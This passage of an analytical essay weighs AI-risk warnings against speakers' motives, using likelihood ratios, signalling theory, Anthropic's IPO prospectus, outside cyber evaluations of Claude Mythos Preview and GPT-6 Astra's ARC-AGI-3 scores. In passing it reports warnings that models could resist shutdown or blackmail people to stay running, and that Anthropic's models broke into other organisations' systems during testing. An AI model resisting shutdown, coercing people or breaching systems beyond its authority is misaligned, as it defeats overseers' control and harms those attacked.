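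The sums are smaller among the critics who write books. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna sell *The AI Con*, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sell *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All four would probably sell fewer copies if they took a middle position. O'Connell, who has never believed the story about extinction, tells his readers that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors over its use of their books. It hadn't paid him when he wrote, so he had reason to be annoyed with the company and also to hope it stayed in business.

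## How to judge a claim about AI apart from the speaker's motives

O'Connell's unpaid settlement is a reason to read his jokes about Anthropic with some caution, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A speaker's motives matter more when listeners have to take more of the claim on trust.

Suppose three people warn about the same AI system. A philosopher argues that the way engineers train it will probably give it the wrong aims. A tester reports that it broke into a practice network in three of ten attempts. An employee says she has seen things inside the company that frighten her. Anyone can go through the philosopher's argument step by step, and another tester can repeat the test. The employee offers only her word, so listeners have to judge her claim mostly by her honesty, her competence and what she stands to gain.

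Most real warnings mix argument with testimony, since even a valid argument may depend on a premise that only insiders can confirm. Splitting an argument into its premises, as Koçak and colleagues did with podcast interviews, helps to find that premise.

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim true or false purely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of later experiments, and its origin in a dream doesn't count against it. Similarly, the fear of superintelligence could be correct even if it spread from a mailing list of people who hoped to live for centuries. Its origin matters only to someone who believes it solely because those people did.

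An *ad hominem* argument answers a claim by attacking the person who makes it. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton held that such attacks are sometimes reasonable. He distinguished attacks on a speaker's character from complaints that her conduct contradicts her words ("Amodei warns about a race while running in it") and complaints that she is biased ("Amodei owns billions in Anthropic shares"). In his view, such complaints usually justify asking the speaker more questions, and they become fallacies when a critic treats them as refutations. He also described *poisoning the well*, in which a critic declares someone so biased that nothing she says can count. Seymour came close to this when he took Anthropic's tolerance of Hubinger's warning as a sign that the company had approved it, since he would presumably have seen a denial as a cover-up.

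Considering a speaker's motives has one legitimate use even when anyone can check the argument. A biased person can say only true things and still mislead by leaving out other relevant facts. So a listener who suspects bias should look for missing evidence, which takes more work than pointing out the bias.

### What someone's word is worth

The likelihood ratio can show how far a motive weakens a statement. It is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. The company would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because danger attracts attention, so its ratio is 1.5. An independent tester would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it were and 5% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of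 18. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 of them dangerous, the company would call 690 dangerous and be right about 270 of them, or 39%. The tester would call 305 dangerous and also be right about 270, or 89%.

| Speaker | Dangerous models called dangerous | Harmless models called dangerous | Chance that a model called dangerous really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 270 of 300 | 420 of 700 | 270 out of 690, or 39% |
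| The independent tester | 270 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 270 out of 305, or 89% |
| Someone who says it regardless | 270 of 300 | 630 of 700 | 270 out of 900, or 30% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by the company's likelihood ratio of 1.5 (90 ÷ 60) gives 4.5 to 7, while multiplying them by the tester's ratio of 18 (90 ÷ 5) gives 54 to 7.

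People who call the warnings marketing usually mean that the speaker is like the one in the last row. If they are right, the warning is no evidence either way, and a listener should go back to the 30% she started with. She has no reason to conclude, as many do, that the danger is small. A warning lowers the probability only if the speaker is more likely to give it when it is false. Perhaps a company with a weak product has more need to exaggerate, and would say "dangerous" 90% of the time about a harmless model and only 60% of the time about a dangerous one. That would need a separate argument, and even then the probability would fall only from 30% to 22%.

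The calculation also implies that if a company tends to exaggerate danger, its reassurances are good evidence of safety. If the company in the first row called its model harmless, the chance that the model is dangerous would drop from 30% to about 10%, because a company that readily calls its models dangerous would rarely call a dangerous one harmless. A critic who thinks a company exaggerates danger therefore can't consistently treat its reassurances as almost no evidence of safety, as the tobacco industry's record would suggest.

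These percentages are made up. The 60% is the hard one to estimate, and a company's record is probably the best guide to it. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 counts against the company, but only a little, because it was fairly mild.

### Talk that costs nothing

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased speaker can communicate by *cheap talk*, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can check. In their best-known example, the speaker knows some quantity, say how dangerous an AI model is, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to react in proportion to the true value, and the speaker wants a reaction that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*.

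If *b* is zero, the speaker can report the exact value and the listener can believe it. If *b* is 0.1, the listener can't believe an exact report, because the speaker would inflate it. But the speaker can still credibly say "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. A listener who hears "low" reacts at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" reacts at 0.65. A speaker who knows the true value is exactly 0.3 would like a reaction of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by lying. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message carries any information.

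A moderately biased speaker can convey some information, but only vaguely. A company that wants people to be slightly more impressed than they should be can credibly distinguish a serious danger from a trivial one, but not a 40% chance from a 60% one. This assumes that listeners know which way the speaker is biased, which is a problem with AI companies because they may want investors to think a model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe.

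A costly signal can communicate more, but only if sending it is harder for someone who doesn't mean it. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that employers could infer something about a graduate from her degree even if she had learned nothing useful, provided that studying was harder for less able people.

This autumn Dario Amodei listed such acts in reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the list included delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively, clashing with the Department of War, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's items were expensive, though he thinks other considerations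 forced the company to act in several cases. Amodei pointed out that a critic could allege an ulterior motive for each item on his list.

He is right, and his point weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. Delaying Mythos cost Anthropic sales but also brought it a lot of press, so a cynical company might have done the same. The clash with a powerful government department is harder to explain as a sales technique. Even a perfect costly signal would show only that Amodei believes what he says. Similarly, Jacob Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he was frightened, but much weaker evidence that his fear was justified.

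### Admissions and long records

Similarly, American rules of evidence sometimes let a judge admit a second-hand statement if it was so damaging to the person who made it that no reasonable person would have made it without believing it.

Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into other organisations' systems was against its commercial interest, at least in that it sells a product to security-conscious businesses. But Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter, according to Calvin's list. It is sensible to accept the admission that the break-ins happened and to treat the company's explanation as ordinary testimony from an interested party.

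People can also fake candour by making small admissions. Parmy Olson notes in The Straits Times that studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers can be more persuasive after admitting some weaknesses, especially with educated or sceptical audiences. And it isn't always clear what an AI company's interest is, because saying that its model is dangerous hurts the company with voters but may help it with customers.

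A long record of concern is harder to fake than candour. Alexander traced Amodei's worry about AI back to 2013, so Amodei is unlikely to have invented it for Anthropic's benefit.

People who admire consistency tend to miss that it can make a warning less informative. Someone who has expected disaster since 2013 would probably have expected it in 2026 whatever the latest model could do. His warning about that model is therefore weak evidence about it, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if he is sincere. Listeners learn more when someone who was relaxed for years becomes alarmed, or the reverse, provided she explains what changed her mind.

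Readers can also check whether a speaker's commitments have lasted as long as their beliefs. Amodei has been consistent about the danger, but his company's plans for responding to it have been much less so. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which the company dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control.

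### What Anthropic told investors

A company can talk to newspapers more or less freely, but shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus. Comparing its press statements with its prospectus is a good way to check whether it tells the public and investors different things.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors of existential risk and told them that models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation. The warning of existential risk was already in the draft described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). This allowed the sale to go ahead, but it doesn't mean the regulator vouched for the filing's contents.

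So Anthropic passed the test, but it was a fairly easy one. Warning newspapers about extinction without telling investors would have been strong evidence of posturing. But an insincere company would also have included the warning in its prospectus, on its lawyers' advice. Shareholders rarely sue a company for exaggerating its risks. A prospectus is therefore much more useful for checking a company's reassurances than its warnings.

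The length of Anthropic's risk section is also weak evidence. It fills 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Many of Anthropic's pages cover risks such as losing staff, opposition to data centres and dependence on a few big customers. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

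Anthropic's prospectus is worded more mildly than Amodei's own statements. In January, he wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The prospectus ties the existential risk to systems developed without enough safeguards and oversight, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes a passage that attributes the concern to people "both within our organization" and outside it. Anthropic also made clear there that its warning about self-preservation referred to advanced future systems, not to Claude's current behavior.

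In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Anthropic's warnings about extinction are stronger in its public essays than in its prospectus. This is a problem for the theory that such warnings are a pitch to investors, because the strongest ones should then appear in the document that investors read. It doesn't prove that the stronger warnings are the sincere ones. Perhaps the prospectus is closer to what the company believes and the essays exaggerate, or perhaps the lawyers wrote the prospectus in their usual style.

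The two accounts match better on policy. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone, that its central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Amodei's public proposals also depend on the whole industry slowing down together. Someone who took "we must pace the frontier" as a promise by Anthropic would have learned from the prospectus that it wasn't one.

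Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer's price for such coverage would be useful evidence about the risk, since the insurer would lose money by setting it too low. The price would not reflect the risk of human extinction, however, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about investors, whose Anthropic shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

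### Predictions somebody can score

Predictions are useful for judging people whose motives are in doubt, because a forecaster's financial interests don't affect whether the event happens. The AI Futures Project, for example, has graded the predictions in *AI 2027*. Several predictions by executives can be checked soon. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents covers the period up to September 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who used to lead Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in February 2026 that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months, or by August 2027.

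Both men predicted only what AI *could* do, which makes their predictions hard to score. If nobody has taken over the internet by next September, Amodei can fairly say that an AI system might have been capable of it but that nobody let it try. To score such a prediction, a listener would need a probability, a date and a test that an outsider could run. When the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration wrote questions whose answers might change their minds, they tried to meet this standard.

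ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general reasoning, gives a better example of how to admit a failed prediction. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its staff expected that even AI systems that solved the test's puzzles would need far more moves than people. ARC Prize later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this expectation was wrong for frontier models. The admission went against its own interest, since a test-maker's reputation depends on finding what machines can't do.

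Forecasting scores accumulate slowly, though, and forecasters mostly choose which of their predictions to publish. As with *AI 2027*, accurate predictions of test results and revenue are little evidence about whether people will keep control of AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When outsiders test a model, readers can rely on their measurements instead of the company's word. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software first.

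In her column that month, Olson described the announcement, with its "slick video", as a familiar publicity technique from a company preparing to sell shares. But she conceded that it was hard to tell how far the warnings were scaremongering without any insight into the model. That was a fair assessment in April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and that Anthropic had not yet reported how many of them anyone had validated.

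Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did have access. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of its expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran the model on two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of a human expert's time. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. In May the institute published results for a newer version of the model.

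| Complete attacks | Mythos Preview, April | Newer version, May | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The figure for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With only ten attempts, two equally good models would still differ by as much as six successes to three more than a third of the time. So the institute's results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview can carry out long attacks on weak networks, but much weaker evidence that it was better at this than its closest rival.

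The institute acknowledged the limits of its tests. Its networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) brought together the public evidence and split Anthropic's claim in two. One part was about exploiting known flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% margin of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a margin of 1 to 5. The margins overlap, but Epoch considered Mythos Preview clearly better. Some people had found the two models equal, which Epoch explained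 by noting that several comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence for the other claim, about finding new flaws, was mixed. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might also have found thousands of flaws on that budget.

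Outsiders who tried to match or repeat the findings were less impressed. The startup AISLE claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, and AISLE has its own AI security business to promote. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. However, curl is among the most heavily inspected programs, so there may have been very little left to find.

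Epoch concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", which seems right. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws has held up well. Its claim about a leap in finding them remains unproven, although the model does seem to raise fewer false alarms than its predecessors, which saves the people who check them a lot of time. Olson's suspicion that Anthropic wanted publicity may also be correct, since a company can advertise a product that works.

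### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of small turn-based games, all of which people can solve, and players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress it when it gets too long.

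| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline number is the best of six results, and the two come from different settings. The fair comparison at maximum effort is 62.7% with 98.6%, which barely changes the conclusion. Astra did better with OpenAI's harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at full effort. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

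Both numbers are correct. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with another company's model, since only the Standard harness treats them alike. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. ARC Prize reports both and says it would expect a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games under the standard conditions.

The mistake was to compare scores from different harnesses. The comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like gap, 62.7% to 7.8%, is still enormous. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web traced the error and admitted making it in its own launch coverage.

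OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number. In July it had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning and so understated what the model could do. The argument was self-serving but also reasonable, because people playing the games can remember what they were thinking. Anyone could assess it without deciding what OpenAI's motives were, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed that the choice of harness mattered a great deal.

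OpenAI was selective in a different way at the launch. Its page introducing the model, *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had beaten the human standard for efficient play on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which the quotation doesn't mention. In its own account, ARC Prize adds that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and clear endings, and that it does not claim Astra is artificial general intelligence.

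### From a test score to a risk

Confirming what a model can do is only the start of estimating the harm it might cause. For Mythos Preview, the harm also depends on who gets access, how many important networks are as poorly defended as the institute's, and whether the owners repair their software before attackers have a similar model. The same ability helps both attackers and defenders, which was the point of Project Glasswing. Epoch thought that general release would make successful attacks more common unless companies learned to repair flaws much faster. That claim is about crime and disruption, and extending it to extinction would take several more steps, none of which the institute tested.

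Astra's score is even less direct evidence of a risk. A machine that can quickly work out an unfamiliar game may be better at many other things, some of them dangerous, but the games give it no chance to steal anything or deceive anyone.

A confirmed capability is even weaker evidence about motive, because an honest company and a greedy one would both announce a powerful model. If testers had found Mythos Preview weak, the charge of salesmanship would have been much more likely to be true. They found it powerful, which rules out only that one possible sign of bad faith.

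### Who lets the testers in

Unlike the hypothetical tester with a likelihood ratio of 18, real testers need the companies' permission, at least before a model goes on sale. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that the AI Security Institute had no access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers, but didn't say whether it had access to the model before release.

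Companies also decide what the testers can see. ARC Prize could not read the reasoning that OpenAI's harness preserved. Epoch took some of its scores from the companies' own reports, and one of the tests on which Mythos Preview gained most was Anthropic's own. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it will publish partly redacted reports on its models' risks and that it aims to have independent outsiders review them. METR has reviewed one such report, and Mowshowitz writes that it questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer willing to criticise a company in public is more credible than one who only approves, though METR presumably wants to be asked for more reviews, which could make it more lenient.

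If worry about future access, or a badly chosen test, made the tester call 20% of harmless models dangerous instead of 5%, a verdict of "dangerous" would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to only 66%, not 89%. A tester that wants to stay on good terms with a company might instead understate a model's danger, while a government institute set up to study powerful AI has some reason to find that AI is powerful. So replacing interested speakers with disinterested ones helps only up to a point. It helps more if testers publish their methods, have a right to publish results that the company dislikes, and don't all use the same tests. Epoch's index, for example, includes the AI Security Institute's scores, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

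In a letter quoted by City AM, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that opinions about AI ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way. He was arguing for an international treaty on superintelligence, and the case for a treaty is much weaker if the warnings are hype. His argument is sound when applied to compulsory testing, because a test would be useful whether it exposed an exaggeration or measured a danger.
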